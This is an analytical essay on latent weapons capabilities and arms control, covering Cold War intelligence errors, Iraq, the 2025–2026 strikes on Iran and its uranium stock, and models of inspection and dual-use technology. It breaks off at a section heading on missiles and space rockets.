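Green and Long's theory needs some adjustment for latent capabilities. A rival can't neutralise an enrichment plant with a technical fix, so it responds with sanctions, bombs or a plant of its own. Japan can publish its plutonium figures because no one is likely to attack it over them. A state with hostile neighbours has more reason to hide its plant, but it can't use a hidden plant to bargain. The theory also deals with states that have something to reveal. A state that has less than its rivals fear can gain from secrecy too, because secrecy lets it bluff.

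### The missile gap

In August 1957 the Soviet Union announced that it had tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), and in October it launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. According to *Starting to Crack a Hard Target* (David, 2020), American intelligence had missed nearly every important Soviet breakthrough of the period, including the first ICBM tests. It then overestimated Soviet capabilities. In February 1959 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, declared that his country was mass-producing ICBMs, and that June two CIA analysts accepted the claim as fact.

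A year later the US intelligence agencies issued a joint forecast of Soviet launchers, with a higher Air Force forecast for the later years. *Closing the Missile Gap* (Parkinson and Potter, 2011), a declassified CIA history, compares both forecasts with the true numbers.

| | Actual launchers | Agencies' forecast | Air Force forecast |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mid-1960 | 4 | 35 | 35 |
| Mid-1961 | 4 | 140–200 | 185 |
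| Mid-1962 | 38 | 250–350 | 385 |
| Mid-1963 | 91 | 350–450 | 640 |

Even the low end of the US intelligence agencies' forecast of the Soviet ICBM force in mid-1961 was 35 times too high. A panel of outside experts had expected 20 to 30 more Soviet test launches by July 1959, and only 15 had taken place by late August. The panel correctly inferred that this was not a crash programme. But the Soviets kept testing the SS-6, their first ICBM, and the analysts reasonably took this as a sign that they would deploy it widely. Moscow, however, had decided to limit deployment because the missile was huge, needed enormous amounts of support equipment and could not stay fuelled for long. The analysts wrongly assumed that the Soviet Union would use its latent capability to field a much larger force.

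American politicians argued about this distinction. In January 1960 the defence secretary, Thomas Gates, told Congress that there was no missile gap, because the intelligence agencies now estimated what the Soviets intended to build rather than what they could build. Senator Lyndon Johnson demanded to know why the method had changed. The new method was better in principle, but it made the forecast depend on Soviet intentions, about which the agencies knew very little.

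By April 1960 a working group had examined about 95 suspected Soviet launch sites and confirmed only one, the test range. Roland Inlow, a CIA analyst, estimated that a large missile force would require up to 500,000 construction workers, but nobody could find any trace of them. The Air Force replied that the agencies were looking in the wrong places. Nobody could refute this, because American U-2 spy planes had photographed only part of the country, and the flights ended when the Soviets shot one down on 1 May. *Penetrating the Iron Curtain* notes that the most exaggerated estimates came from the Air Force, the service most likely to benefit from a large Soviet threat.

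In August 1960 the first successful Corona spy satellite brought back more usable photographs of the Soviet Union than all 24 U-2 flights had. Over the next year, satellites photographed one suspected missile site after another. Many were not missile sites, and others were still at an early stage of construction. In spring 1961 Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet military intelligence colonel spying for the CIA and the British, told them that the missile gap was a hoax. His word alone did not settle the matter, but it agreed with what the satellites were finding. In September 1961 US intelligence agencies cut their estimate of current Soviet strength to between 10 and 25 launchers. The United States had been ahead since 1961 at the latest and probably since 1959.

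Americans believed Khrushchev's bluff for about four years, but it is hard to see what he gained from it. Alarm over his missiles and satellites led Washington to start or speed up about a dozen strategic weapons programmes at once, so he helped to create a real gap in America's favour.

### Biopreparat

Western governments made the opposite mistake with Soviet germ weapons and underestimated the scale of the programme. They suspected that Moscow was breaking the 1972 treaty banning such weapons, and the US Defense Intelligence Agency's 1986 booklet *Soviet Biological Warfare Threat* accused it of doing so. In October 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of the main research institutes, defected to Britain. The programme he described was ten times larger than American or British intelligence had estimated, according to the Federation of American Scientists.

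Pasechnik's institute belonged to Biopreparat, which posed as a civilian biotechnology network. Biopreparat's deputy director, Ken Alibek, defected in 1992 and later told the U.S. Congress that he had been responsible for about 32,000 employees and 40 facilities. He said Biopreparat had over half of the whole programme's staff and sites.

Biopreparat protected its secret with several layers of cover story, according to a University of Maryland (2013) presentation of the history by Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas. Local people were told that an institute did civilian research, and about 15 per cent of the work really was civilian. Employees with more access were told that they were developing defences against germ attack. Only those with a special clearance were officially told that the work was for weapons. At Vector, the virus institute in Siberia, 30 of the 4,200 staff had this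 clearance. Many of the others must have guessed, and Igor Domaradsky, a senior scientist in the programme, thought that only an infant could have failed to understand.

Satellites were much less useful for monitoring biological weapons than for monitoring missiles, because a fermenter that grows bacteria for a vaccine can also grow anthrax, and it sits indoors. A photograph of Biopreparat's plant at Stepnogorsk, in Kazakhstan, could not show what was in its 20,000-litre fermenters. The Biological Weapons Convention did not provide for inspections. After anthrax broke out near a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk in 1979, the Carter and Reagan administrations complained to Moscow six or seven times. Soviet diplomats replied that the Americans were harming the treaty.

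Pasechnik's account gave Britain and the United States enough detail to confront Moscow privately in May 1990. The Soviet government denied everything, but when Alibek delivered the draft reply to Viktor Karpov, a deputy foreign minister, Karpov told him that he knew none of it was true. Western experts visited some sites in 1991, where their hosts continued to lie about what the visitors were seeing. In 1992 President Boris Yeltsin publicly admitted the programme existed, and further visits up to 1994 confirmed what the British and Americans had come to believe. But Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, reports that high-level officials under Vladimir Putin have gone back to saying that the programme was purely defensive.

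The accusers also got some things wrong. The Defense Intelligence Agency's booklet accused Moscow of making fungal toxins and passing them to its allies in Southeast Asia, but Leitenberg and Zilinskas conclude that the Soviets never produced them. They also reject Alibek's public claim, which he had not made in his debriefings, that the Soviets had germ warheads for the SS-18, a large ICBM. The aircraft bombs and sprayers that the Soviets did develop could not reach the continental United States outside Alaska, according to the Virtual Biosecurity Center's *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*.

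Green and Long's theory can explain part of the secrecy. Soviet scientists were designing strains to defeat vaccines and antibiotics, so disclosure would have helped the West prepare. But Moscow also had a simpler reason to hide the programme, having signed a treaty that banned it. Because the weapons were secret, they could not deter anyone, and historians still don't know what the Soviet military planned to do with them.

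Soviet leaders also misjudged the United States. The United States gave up its germ weapons in 1969 and invited Soviet ministers to see the converted facilities, but the ministers were dismissive. Meanwhile, American intelligence was using double agents to persuade the Soviets that a secret American programme continued. *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (Bangor Daily News, 2012) reports that Leitenberg and Zilinskas suggest this deception may have led the Soviets to expand their anthrax production. This is plausible but uncertain, since no available Politburo document mentions the deception.

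### Iraq before 2003

American analysts had good reasons to distrust Iraq. After the 1991 Gulf War, UN inspectors exposed a germ-weapons programme inside Iraq's dual-use biological plants, despite "prodigious efforts" to mask it (Smithson, 2025). In October 2002 the US intelligence agencies judged that Iraq still had biological and chemical weapons, including at least 100 and possibly 500 tonnes of chemical agent, and that it was rebuilding its nuclear programme.

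Iraq had no such stockpiles. The Iraq Survey Group, an American-led team that searched the country after the invasion of March 2003, concluded that Iraq had ended its nuclear programme and destroyed its undeclared chemical weapons in 1991. It found only a small number of old chemical munitions. In 2005 the presidential WMD Commission told George W. Bush that the intelligence agencies had been "dead wrong" in almost all their pre-war judgments about these weapons.

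Some of the mistaken evidence involved dual-use goods. Iraq had tried to buy high-strength aluminium tubes, which the CIA thought were for centrifuges. Experts at the US Department of Energy correctly thought they were better suited to ordinary artillery rockets. Much of the case that Iraq had germ weapons came from an Iraqi defector in Germany, code-named Curveball, who described mobile laboratories that did not exist. The commission called it a major failure that the Defense Intelligence Agency did not even try to validate his reports, and it found that analysts had discounted early signs of trouble with him.

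Saddam Hussein had disarmed but didn't make this clearer, perhaps partly because he was worried about Iran, which Iraq had fought from 1980 to 1988. After his capture he told an FBI interviewer that he had worried more about Iran discovering Iraq's weakness than about how the United States would react if he kept inspectors out. He needed Washington to believe that the weapons were gone and Tehran to suspect that he still had them, but he couldn't easily convince Washington without also convincing Tehran. He was attempting what Fuhrmann calls deterrence by doubt.

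The explanation is probably incomplete, because a defeated leader has a motive to present his failures as strategy. The political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer puts more weight on how hard it was to confess, because Iraqi officials had lied to inspectors for years and each new admission suggested there was more to find. Both explanations could be true, and both help explain why Iraq's denials persuaded so few people.

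Inspectors returned to Iraq in November 2002 and found no stockpiles in almost four months. This should have changed minds more than it did, but the earlier calculation suggests why it didn't. An analyst who began 90 per cent sure that Iraq had weapons, and who thought inspectors had a 70 per cent chance of missing them, should still have been 86 per cent sure after they found nothing. The larger mistake was being so sure before the inspections, on evidence as weak as Curveball's.

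### Photographs, insiders and searches

Photographs did the most to correct the missile error because launch sites are large and stand in the open. A satellite that covers the whole country can count them or show that there are none. Bird and Bird describe the real task as proving that launchers were absent, which required pictures of every place where one might be.

Photographs could show Biopreparat's buildings but not their purpose, so Western governments depended on an insider coming forward, which they could not arrange. Pasechnik defected 17 years after the Soviet Union signed the treaty, and outsiders might have gone on underestimating the programme for many more years if he had not. Anything small or indoors that resembles ordinary civilian work is hard to judge for the same reason, including much of what the United States and China would like to know about each other's AI.

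Insiders can also mislead, as Curveball did. Penkovsky and Pasechnik were more useful largely because others could check what they said. Penkovsky supplied about 5,000 pages of Soviet documents, and satellites provided independent evidence about the missiles. Alibek and the site visits supported Pasechnik's main claims. American intelligence officers never questioned Curveball directly before the war, because the German service that handled him would not let them.

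The Iraq Survey Group could go anywhere, read government files and question captured officials, which allowed it to establish that the weapons were gone. But it had this access only because the United States had already invaded.

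## When does a latent capability provoke an attack?

In June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed Iran's enrichment plants, although Iran had not built a nuclear weapon. This was a preventive attack, meaning one intended to stop a rival from gaining a capability later. Nobody has bombed the plants in Japan or the Netherlands, so latency alone does not provoke an attack. But accepting inspections doesn't guarantee safety. Fuhrmann's *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs* covers more than ten military strikes on nuclear programmes, many of them officially peaceful and under IAEA safeguards.

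### When a strike looks worthwhile

Suppose, in a toy example with invented numbers, that an attacker would lose 30 from a rival's weapon and 12 from striking, in whatever units it uses to compare losses. A fully successful strike prevents the loss of 30 if the rival has a weapons programme and prevents nothing if it doesn't, but the attacker loses 12 either way. If the attacker puts the chance of a programme at *p*, striking is worthwhile when 30*p* is greater than 12, or when *p* is above 40 per cent. At 45 per cent, the attacker would strike even though it thought the rival was probably not building a weapon.

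Few strikes are fully successful, because bombs don't destroy what engineers know and a government can rebuild. If a strike removes only half the expected loss, it saves 15*p*, and the threshold rises to 80 per cent. If it removes less than 40 per cent, it saves less than 12, so it isn't worthwhile even for an attacker that is certain.

More effective strikes can lead to more mistaken attacks. If the attacker's estimates are accurate and it acts right at the threshold, it will hit a state with no weapons programme 60 per cent of the time when its strikes are fully effective, but only 20 per cent when they are half effective. Reducing the cost of a strike also lowers the threshold. But a rival that can retaliate hard enough to raise that cost above 30 is safe from attack, however suspicious it looks.

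### What each side knows

Debs and Monteiro (2014), in *Known Unknowns*, show that the threat of a strike deters a rival from starting a weapons programme, and so makes the strike unnecessary, when the attacker can see perfectly whether the rival is investing in weapons. The rival knows that a programme would be attacked before it produced a weapon, so it doesn't start one.

If the attacker might miss the programme, the rival may gamble on finishing before anyone can react. Suppose a weapon would bring the rival a gain of 20 and a strike a loss of 40. If the attacker would notice the programme in time with probability *d*, the expected gain from building is 20(1 − *d*) − 40*d*, which is positive only when *d* is below one third. The attacker can therefore deter this rival with imperfect intelligence, as long as it would catch more than a third of programmes in time. If it can't, it knows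 the rival is tempted to build, so it may strike without conclusive evidence. Some of those strikes will hit states that aren't building anything, as the 2003 invasion of Iraq did.

Strikes on suspicion make the threat of attack a weaker deterrent, because a state has a reason to hold back only if holding back keeps it safe. Suppose the rival in the example faces a 30 per cent chance of a strike even if it builds nothing. Its expected loss from restraint is then 12, and the attacker has to catch more than 53 per cent of programmes to make restraint the better choice.

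### Watching and waiting

An attacker may know that a programme exists and still not know how close it is to success. Bas and Coe (2012), in *Arms Diffusion and War*, study this problem with a model of two states bargaining over something worth 1 in each period. One state has a new weapon, and the other has a chance *λ* of getting it in the next period. The state without the weapon can't credibly promise not to exploit it later. The most it can offer to avoid an attack is everything in dispute until the weapon arrives. The armed state attacks anyway if

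*λk*(*s* − *c*) > 1 − *w*

where *s* is how far the rival's weapon would reduce the armed state's chance of winning a war, *c* is the two sides' combined cost of war, *w* is what fighting now is worth to the armed state (its chance of winning minus its own costs), and *k* is the weight it puts on the future. The right-hand side is what it gives up by fighting instead of accepting the rival's best offer.

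Suppose the armed state would win a war now with 90 per cent probability, but only 50 per cent once its rival has the weapon. War costs each side 0.1, and *k* is 9. The armed state then attacks if its rival's chance of getting the weapon in any one period is above about 11 per cent. If the combined cost of war were larger than the shift in power, it would never attack, even if its rival were certain to get the weapon in the next period.

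In practice *λ* usually rises as a programme advances, so an attacker has reason to put off war until success looks near. Waiting is risky because the rival may finish sooner than expected. Bas and Coe think this partly explains why President Truman did not use force to protect the American nuclear monopoly. The Soviet Union first tested a nuclear weapon in 1949, much earlier than Washington had expected.

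The rival's best response is to hide its progress, so that a potential attacker never has an obvious moment to act. An attacker that could see every step would strike just before the last one. Reassuring statements don't help, since a state would call its progress slow whether or not that was true. Inspections can help, but mainly if the state's progress really is slow.

In Bas and Coe's later model, *A Dynamic Theory of Nuclear Proliferation and Preventive War* (2016), the rival chooses whether to invest, and the attacker sees both its efforts and its progress only imperfectly. Outcomes depend heavily on luck and include surprise weapons, crises over suspected progress and possibly mistaken wars. Bas and Coe also find that better monitoring can encourage proliferation. One plausible reason is that an attacker confident of being warned can wait longer, which makes the early stages of a programme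 safer for the rival.

A large latent capability shortens the time a rival has to respond, so the rival gets much less warning and has to guess at intent or accept the risk. A state can therefore become a target by adding centrifuges and uranium, even if its intentions haven't changed.

### Iran's hedge and the 2015 deal

Iran insists that its nuclear programme is peaceful. The IAEA and Western governments say that it had an organised weapons programme until 2003, according to PBS's *UN nuclear watchdog says it's unable to verify whether Iran has suspended*. Since then it has looked much like Narang's hard hedger. It has powerful enemies and no formal protector, and it built up the means to make bomb material, but no one has shown publicly that it decided to make a bomb. From 2006 the UN Security Council repeatedly ordered it to suspend enrichment, but it kept enriching.

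In July 2015 Iran reached a deal with the United States, China, Russia, Britain, France, Germany and the European Union. The American negotiators sought terms that would lengthen Iran's breakout time to at least a year, from two or three months. Iran agreed to enrich uranium to no more than 3.67 per cent, to keep no more than 300 kilograms of it, and to enrich with only about 5,000 centrifuges. Iran kept a latent capability, but its rivals gained enough warning that they could wait rather than attack.

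President Trump withdrew the United States from the deal in May 2018. Iran began dropping its commitments a year later and had dropped them all by 23 February 2021, according to the IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025). In June 2022 Iran had the agency's deal-related cameras and other monitoring equipment removed. The IAEA then lost track of how many centrifuges Iran was making and says it will never be able to restore that record.

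Iran started enriching uranium to 60 per cent in April 2021. Reaching that level takes about 99 per cent of the work of enriching to the 90 per cent needed for a weapon. The European Union told the IAEA's board that Iran's stock of highly enriched uranium had "no credible civilian justification". Iran may have wanted the stock mainly as something to give up in negotiations, but it would have looked the same to outsiders if Iran had been preparing to build a bomb.

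### Counting the bombs

The IAEA treats 25 kilograms of uranium-235 as roughly the amount needed for one bomb. About 42 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent contains that much (25 ÷ 0.6). Dividing the agency's figures for Iran's stock of this material by 42 gives the number of bombs the stock could supply after further enrichment.

| Date | Stock enriched to 60% | Bombs' worth |
| --- | --- | --- |
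| October 2024 | 182 kg | 4.3 |
| February 2025 | 275 kg | 6.5 |
| May 2025 | 409 kg | 9.7 |
| 13 June 2025 | 441 kg | 10.5 |

ThePrint also reports ten weapons' worth. The figure is rough, since further enrichment loses some uranium-235 to waste and a skilled designer might need less than 25 kilograms per weapon. It also leaves out more than six tonnes of less enriched uranium, which Iran could have used more slowly.

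How fast Iran could have moved depended on its centrifuges as well as its uranium stock. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Analysis of IAEA Iran Verification and Monitoring Report* (2024) estimated that Iran could make its first 25 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium, enough for one bomb, in a week or less, using only part of its 60 per cent stock and four cascades (linked groups) of advanced centrifuges. Four cascades were about 3 per cent of the 125 full-sized ones Iran had installed by June 2025. An attacker that wanted to rule out a breakout therefore had to destroy nearly all the cascades or put the uranium out of reach.

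The IAEA aims to verify highly enriched uranium every month, which is too seldom to catch a breakout that takes a week. In practice its inspectors visited Iran's plants more often, and were at Fordow, the underground plant near Qom, on 10 June 2025 and at a pilot plant at Natanz the next day. But the institute warned that the agency might not detect a breakout promptly if Iran delayed access. Iran would still have needed months to turn the uranium into a usable weapon, so its rivals would have had more than a week to respond if they could find where it had taken the material.

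### June 2025

On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board found that Iran was not complying with its safeguards agreement, because it had not cooperated over undeclared nuclear material at several sites. The same day, Iran told the agency that it planned a new enrichment plant at Isfahan and would install more advanced centrifuges at Fordow. The IAEA arranged to inspect the new plant on 13 June, but Israel attacked Iran that morning. The United States bombed three nuclear sites on 22 June, and the fighting stopped two days later.

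The United States and Israel had not publicly agreed that Iran was building a weapon. In March the US director of national intelligence, Tulsi Gabbard, had told Congress that American agencies still judged that it was not. Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, said that Iran had recently taken new steps to turn its uranium into a weapon. If the American agencies were right, the strikes hit a state with a large latent capability but no active weapons programme. Debs and Monteiro's argument allows for such an attack.

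A lower cost of attacking could also explain the timing. In 2024 Israel badly damaged Iran's air defences and Hezbollah, the Lebanese armed group that Iran relied on to retaliate. If that cut the cost of a strike in the toy example from 12 to 6, the threshold would fall from 40 per cent to 20. Israel could then have decided to attack without becoming any more suspicious of Iran.

Satellite pictures indicated heavy damage. The strikes destroyed the above-ground part of the pilot plant at Natanz and apparently hit the underground halls. The IAEA expected very significant damage at Fordow. It is much less clear what happened to the uranium. On the first day of the attack, Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, wrote to the agency that Iran would take "special measures to protect our nuclear equipment and materials". Iran may have moved some of the uranium before the American bombers arrived.

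### What inspectors no longer know

The IAEA pulled its inspectors out by the end of June 2025, and in July Iran passed a law suspending cooperation. In September the two sides agreed in Cairo on how inspections would resume, but Iran ended that agreement on 20 November, after the agency's board passed another resolution against it. The table's last column is based mainly on Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026), which describes the agency's confidential November report.

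| | Just before the attack | November 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 60% uranium | 440.9 kg, of which the IAEA had verified 432.9 kg | Amount unknown; the IAEA believes much of it is in tunnels at Isfahan |
| Centrifuges | Over 20,000 installed at three plants; any others unknown | Unknown |
| Enrichment plants | Three operating and a fourth just declared | Three destroyed or badly damaged; the IAEA has never inspected the fourth and doesn't know exactly where it is |

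Before the attack, the IAEA had directly verified all but 8 kilograms of its reported figure for Iran's stock of uranium enriched to 60 per cent. By June 2026 it could not give "any information on the current size, composition or whereabouts" of Iran's enriched uranium (*Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement*, 2026). The figure people still quote, enough for ten bombs, describes the stock on 13 June 2025. Iran may since have lost some of the uranium under rubble, or enriched more of it.

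Estimates of breakout time have become even less reliable, because they also depend on how many centrifuges still work. If Iran can reach part of the old stock and has four advanced cascades running somewhere, the institute's estimate of about a week could still hold. If the uranium is buried and the centrifuges are wrecked, Iran may have no practical way to break out for years. There is very little public evidence to narrow that range.

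Without inspectors, Iran is also less able to show that it has no weapons programme. Suppose the attacker in the toy example puts the chance of a programme at 50 per cent, above its 40 per cent threshold for striking. If inspectors who would catch a programme nine times out of ten find nothing, the attacker's estimate should drop to about 9 per cent, and it should call off the strike. With no inspectors, its estimate stays at 50 per cent. The June 2025 strikes reduced Iran's capabilities but also left its rivals knowing much less about what remained.

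### The war of 2026

In early February 2026 the IAEA saw regular vehicle traffic around the entrance to the Isfahan tunnels in commercial satellite images and asked Iran for access. Iran replied that attacks and continuing threats had made normal inspections "legally untenable and materially impracticable". American and Iranian negotiators held indirect talks in Geneva on 17 and 26 February, and the agency's head, Rafael Grossi, advised on verification. On 28 February the United States and Israel attacked again, starting a war that still had no settlement in early December.

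Bas and Coe had noted that an attacker might have to repeat a limited strike, and the United States and Israel went back to war with Iran after eight months. But the 2026 war is weaker evidence about latency than the 2025 strikes, because American and Israeli officials gave shifting reasons for it, including Iran's nuclear programme, its missiles, its support for armed groups abroad and its violent suppression of protests. The war also killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, who had issued a religious ruling against nuclear weapons. His death makes Iran's future intentions harder to judge from its past behaviour.

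Since the war began, the agency has reported only one inspection, at the Bushehr nuclear power station in June. In November Iran said that talks about monitoring could not proceed while it was under threat of attack (Associated Press, *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring can't proceed*, 2026). It also said it was committed to resuming inspections when conditions allowed.

Iran's refusal of inspections is fairly weak evidence of a weapons programme. Bas and Coe's argument implies that a state making little progress should eventually want inspectors to confirm it, but that assumes a favourable report would prevent an attack. Iran's leaders could reasonably fear that inspectors would help the country's enemies locate whatever uranium survived, so they might refuse even if they had nothing new to hide.

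The uranium is also a central point of dispute in the attempts to end the war. On 11 November Mohsen Rezaei, who heads Iran's Supreme National Security Council, said that Iran "will not remove a single atom", according to RFE/RL's *Iranian Security Chief Insists Enriched Uranium Won't Leave Country* (2026). Ten days later the foreign minister said that Iran could accept a deal on the stock if it stayed in the country and the terms reflected Iran's needs, according to El Plural's *Irán aceptaría un acuerdo con EEUU sobre su uranio enriquecido* (2026). Both conditions conflicted with Washington's. Large-scale fighting had mostly stopped by then, but the American blockade of Iranian ports continued. Iran would lose most of its remaining hedge by giving up the uranium, but its enemies would still have a reason to attack if it kept the stock without inspections.

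### Too close to a bomb, or too far from one?

One reading of Iran's experience is that its latent capability provoked the June 2025 strikes. They concentrated on the plants and sites behind that capability, and came after Iran's stock of uranium enriched to 60 per cent had more than doubled in under eight months. Israel and the United States did not bomb Iran's nuclear sites while the 2015 deal was working, when Iran was a year from having the material for a bomb and inspectors had wide access. On this view, Iran's mistake was to let its capability grow while giving others less and less reason to trust it. However, Hezbollah was also much stronger in those years, so the deal may not be the only reason Israel and the United States held back.

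The opposite reading is that Israel and the United States attacked Iran because it had no weapon. Its proponents usually point to North Korea, which tested its first bomb in 2006 and has not faced an American attack since. Iran had also tried what Fuhrmann calls deterrence by proliferation. In May 2024 Kamal Kharrazi, an adviser to Khamenei, said that Iran would change its nuclear doctrine if Israel threatened its existence. This threat to build a bomb did not stop Israel from attacking thirteen months later, though an actual bomb might have.

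The comparison with North Korea has a serious weakness, because Iran was less able to retaliate. North Korea survived the years before it had a bomb partly because its artillery threatened Seoul, the South Korean capital. In the toy example, its retaliation would have pushed the attacker's loss from a strike above 30. A visible rush by Iran to build a bomb would probably have brought the attack forward. Having a bomb also doesn't prevent every attack, since Iran fired missiles at nuclear-armed Israel in 2024.

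The two readings are compatible. Iran's latent capability was large enough to alarm its enemies but too small to deter them. A finished arsenal might well have been safer, but a government can't build one without passing through the period when an attack is most likely. For a state with strong enemies and weak means of retaliation, the better-supported lesson is that it is dangerous to stay very close to a bomb while shutting inspectors out.

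### Osirak

In June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-built research reactor near Baghdad that had not yet started operating. Israel feared that Iraq would use it to make plutonium for a nuclear weapon. The reactor was under IAEA safeguards and French technicians worked there, so Iraq would have found it hard to divert much plutonium unnoticed.

The attack may have led Iraq to start the weapons programme it was meant to prevent. Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer concluded from Iraqi sources that Iraq had been drifting towards a weapons option in 1981 but had no dedicated weapons programme. After the strike, Saddam Hussein ordered a secret one. Its scientists gave up on the reactor and worked on enriching uranium at sites inspectors did not know about. By the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq was approaching the ability to build a bomb.

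Defenders of the strike can fairly reply that Saddam might have ordered a weapons programme anyway, and that enrichment was a slower and harder route than the reactor. Braut-Hegghammer agrees that it was harder. The strike probably delayed an Iraqi bomb made with plutonium from Osirak, but it also pushed Iraq from a visible site to hidden ones, which were exposed only because of a war fought for other reasons.

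Iran would have much less to build if it responded in the same way. Iraq had no enrichment industry in 1981 and spent a decade trying to build one. Iran already has the expertise and probably some of the uranium, so it might need only a small hidden plant. But Israeli intelligence has penetrated Iran far more deeply than anyone penetrated Iraq in the 1980s, and Iran's leaders have seen that its enemies are willing to attack again. That makes a secret programme riskier to start, although it also gives them a stronger reason to want the bomb.

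## Why have some dual-use technologies been brought under arms control and not others?

An inspector who sees enough to rule out cheating on an arms control agreement may also see enough to help an enemy plan an attack. Iran's leaders, for example, had reason to fear in 2026 that inspectors would help their enemies find whatever uranium had survived. Most attempts at arms control face a version of this problem, and Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, treat it as the main reason governments seldom agree to limit their weapons. The world spent about $2.7 trillion on its armed forces in 2016. Many rivals could have kept the same balance of power for much less by agreeing not to build weapons, but each would have wanted to inspect the other, which carries this risk.

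### What inspectors give away

Coe and Vaynman model a bargain between a state that could arm and a rival that wants to make sure it doesn't. The rival can rely on its own satellites and spies, which they call a closed deal, or the state can let inspectors in, which they call an open deal. Either way, the monitoring has to be good enough that the state would lose by cheating. Leaving out a discount for gains that come later, this requires

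[*λ* + *τ*(1 − *λ*)]*S* ≥ *λG* − *C*

Here *λ* is the chance that a secret effort produces the weapon in one period, and *τ* is the chance that the rival detects an effort that hasn't yet succeeded. *S* is the largest reward the rival can offer for compliance, *G* is how much better off the state would be with the weapon than under the rival's punishment, and *C* is the cost of the effort. The state loses the reward if the rival catches it, and also if the effort succeeds, because everyone will then see the weapon.

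Suppose, with invented numbers, that *S* is 10, *G* is 50 and *C* is 1. If a secret effort has a 10 per cent chance of success in each period, the rival needs to detect at least 33 per cent of attempts. If a larger latent capability raises that chance to 20 per cent, the rival needs to detect about 88 per cent.

An open deal also has to be safe for the state being inspected. Suppose that inspectors who could detect more than 60 per cent of attempts would learn so much about the state's defences that its rival would rather attack than keep the deal. The slower state can still accept inspections that detect between 33 and 60 per cent of attempts, but no level of inspection works for the faster one. A large latent capability can therefore rule out an agreement even if the state has no plans to use it.

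Coe and Vaynman find that if inspections revealed nothing of military value, a deal would always be possible, however fast the state could arm. The rival would see any cheating at once and could respond just as it would have without a deal. This conclusion seems a little too strong, because a rival that had stopped its own weapons work under the deal would probably respond more slowly.

They apply the argument to Iraq, where it adds to the usual explanations of why Saddam Hussein obstructed inspectors. The security office that had hidden his weapons programmes also guarded him. Inspectors wanted to see his palaces because they were big enough to conceal weapons work, but he also lived in them. Nearly all the visits that Iraq obstructed were to sites like these. The United States was trying to have Saddam overthrown, and the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams. In captured recordings,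 he and his officials discuss whether giving in to the inspectors would endanger the regime.

This is good evidence that Iraq had something other than weapons to protect. Coe and Vaynman go further, arguing that the 2003 war would not have happened without the trade-off. That is harder to accept, since the United States invaded even after returning inspectors had found no stockpiles. They also suggest that a neutral inspector could avoid the trade-off by reporting only whether a state was complying. But the teams the CIA infiltrated worked for the United Nations, so a state with powerful enemies might not trust any inspector to be neutral.

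Negotiators can sometimes design inspections that reveal fewer secrets. In the early 1980s the United States and the Soviet Union discussed limits on land-based intermediate-range missiles, and the Americans proposed inspections of any missile-related site at any time. Some called this the "Fruit Loops" proposal, because it would have let the Soviets inspect a breakfast cereal factory. American officials then realised that Soviet inspectors would have the same rights in the United States, where they might learn about stealth technology and radar.

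The INF Treaty, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1987, included permanent monitoring at the gates of one factory in each country. The Soviet factory made the SS-25, which the treaty allowed, and had made the SS-20, which it banned. The two missiles had the same first stage. According to Coe and Vaynman, American engineers developed an X-ray device that measured the second stage through the missile's closed container. This was enough to tell the missiles apart and revealed very little else.

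Soviet leaders had also changed their minds about what they were protecting from inspectors. When the Politburo discussed inspections of conventional forces in 1986, Sergei Akhromeev, the head of the General Staff, objected that foreigners would "see all that shame", meaning how weak and disorganised some Soviet divisions were. The political leaders overruled him. A government that says inspections would endanger its security may partly fear that they would embarrass its generals, so outsiders can easily overestimate how severe the trade-off between transparency and security is.

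### Distinguishability and integration

Coe and Vaynman expect the trade-off to be worse for weapons that are small, quick to make or close to other secrets. In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) develop this into a general theory of dual-use technology. They argue that the prospects for an agreement depend on how easy it is to tell military from civilian use (distinguishability) and how widely armed forces and the economy use the technology (integration).

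How easily a technology's military and civilian versions can be told apart depends on whether they have different physical features or production methods, whether armed forces deploy theirs in a recognisable way, and how quickly someone could convert one version into the other. If observers can't tell the versions apart from a distance, the parties to an agreement have to look more closely.

Integration determines how much an inspection could harm the inspected country. A highly integrated technology tends to be cheap and widespread, so an inspector checking one thing sees many others. If an agreement limited armed drones, inspectors could visit a civilian drone factory to confirm that it wasn't making them, but they would also learn about the country's capacity to produce other military drones in a war, and perhaps about the designs of its commercial ones. That information would help an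 enemy choose targets and a competitor copy products.

To test the theory, Vaynman and Volpe tried to cover every kind of weapon, or vehicle for carrying weapons, that states have used since the industrial revolution. They identified 24 technologies and split five of them into two periods because their properties had changed, which made 29 cases.

| | Low integration | High integration |
| --- | --- | --- |
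| **Easy to distinguish** | 2 cases: long-range rockets since 1970, spacecraft before 1970. Few obstacles to agreement. | 16 cases, including warships, aircraft and artillery. Inspections are risky, but states can often do without them. |
| **Hard to distinguish** | 6 cases: nuclear and chemical technology, hypersonic vehicles, early biotechnology, early firearms, and long-range rockets before 1970. States need inspections but can often accept them. | 5 cases: cyber weapons, modern drones, motor vehicles, biotechnology since 1953, spacecraft since 1970. A "dead zone" for agreements. |

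When states have limited weapons that are easy to distinguish but highly integrated, they have often relied on their own intelligence. When they did allow inspectors in, they restricted where the inspectors could go. The Korean armistice of 1953, for example, let inspectors count incoming weapons only at designated ports of entry.

The study's wide coverage is a strength, because it kept Vaynman and Volpe from choosing only convenient examples. But they judged both the properties of each technology and why each negotiation succeeded or failed, often knowing the outcome. The cases are also very unevenly spread. The study's claim about the best conditions for arms control rests on two cases, both mainly about the United States and the Soviet Union.

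### Missiles and space rockets

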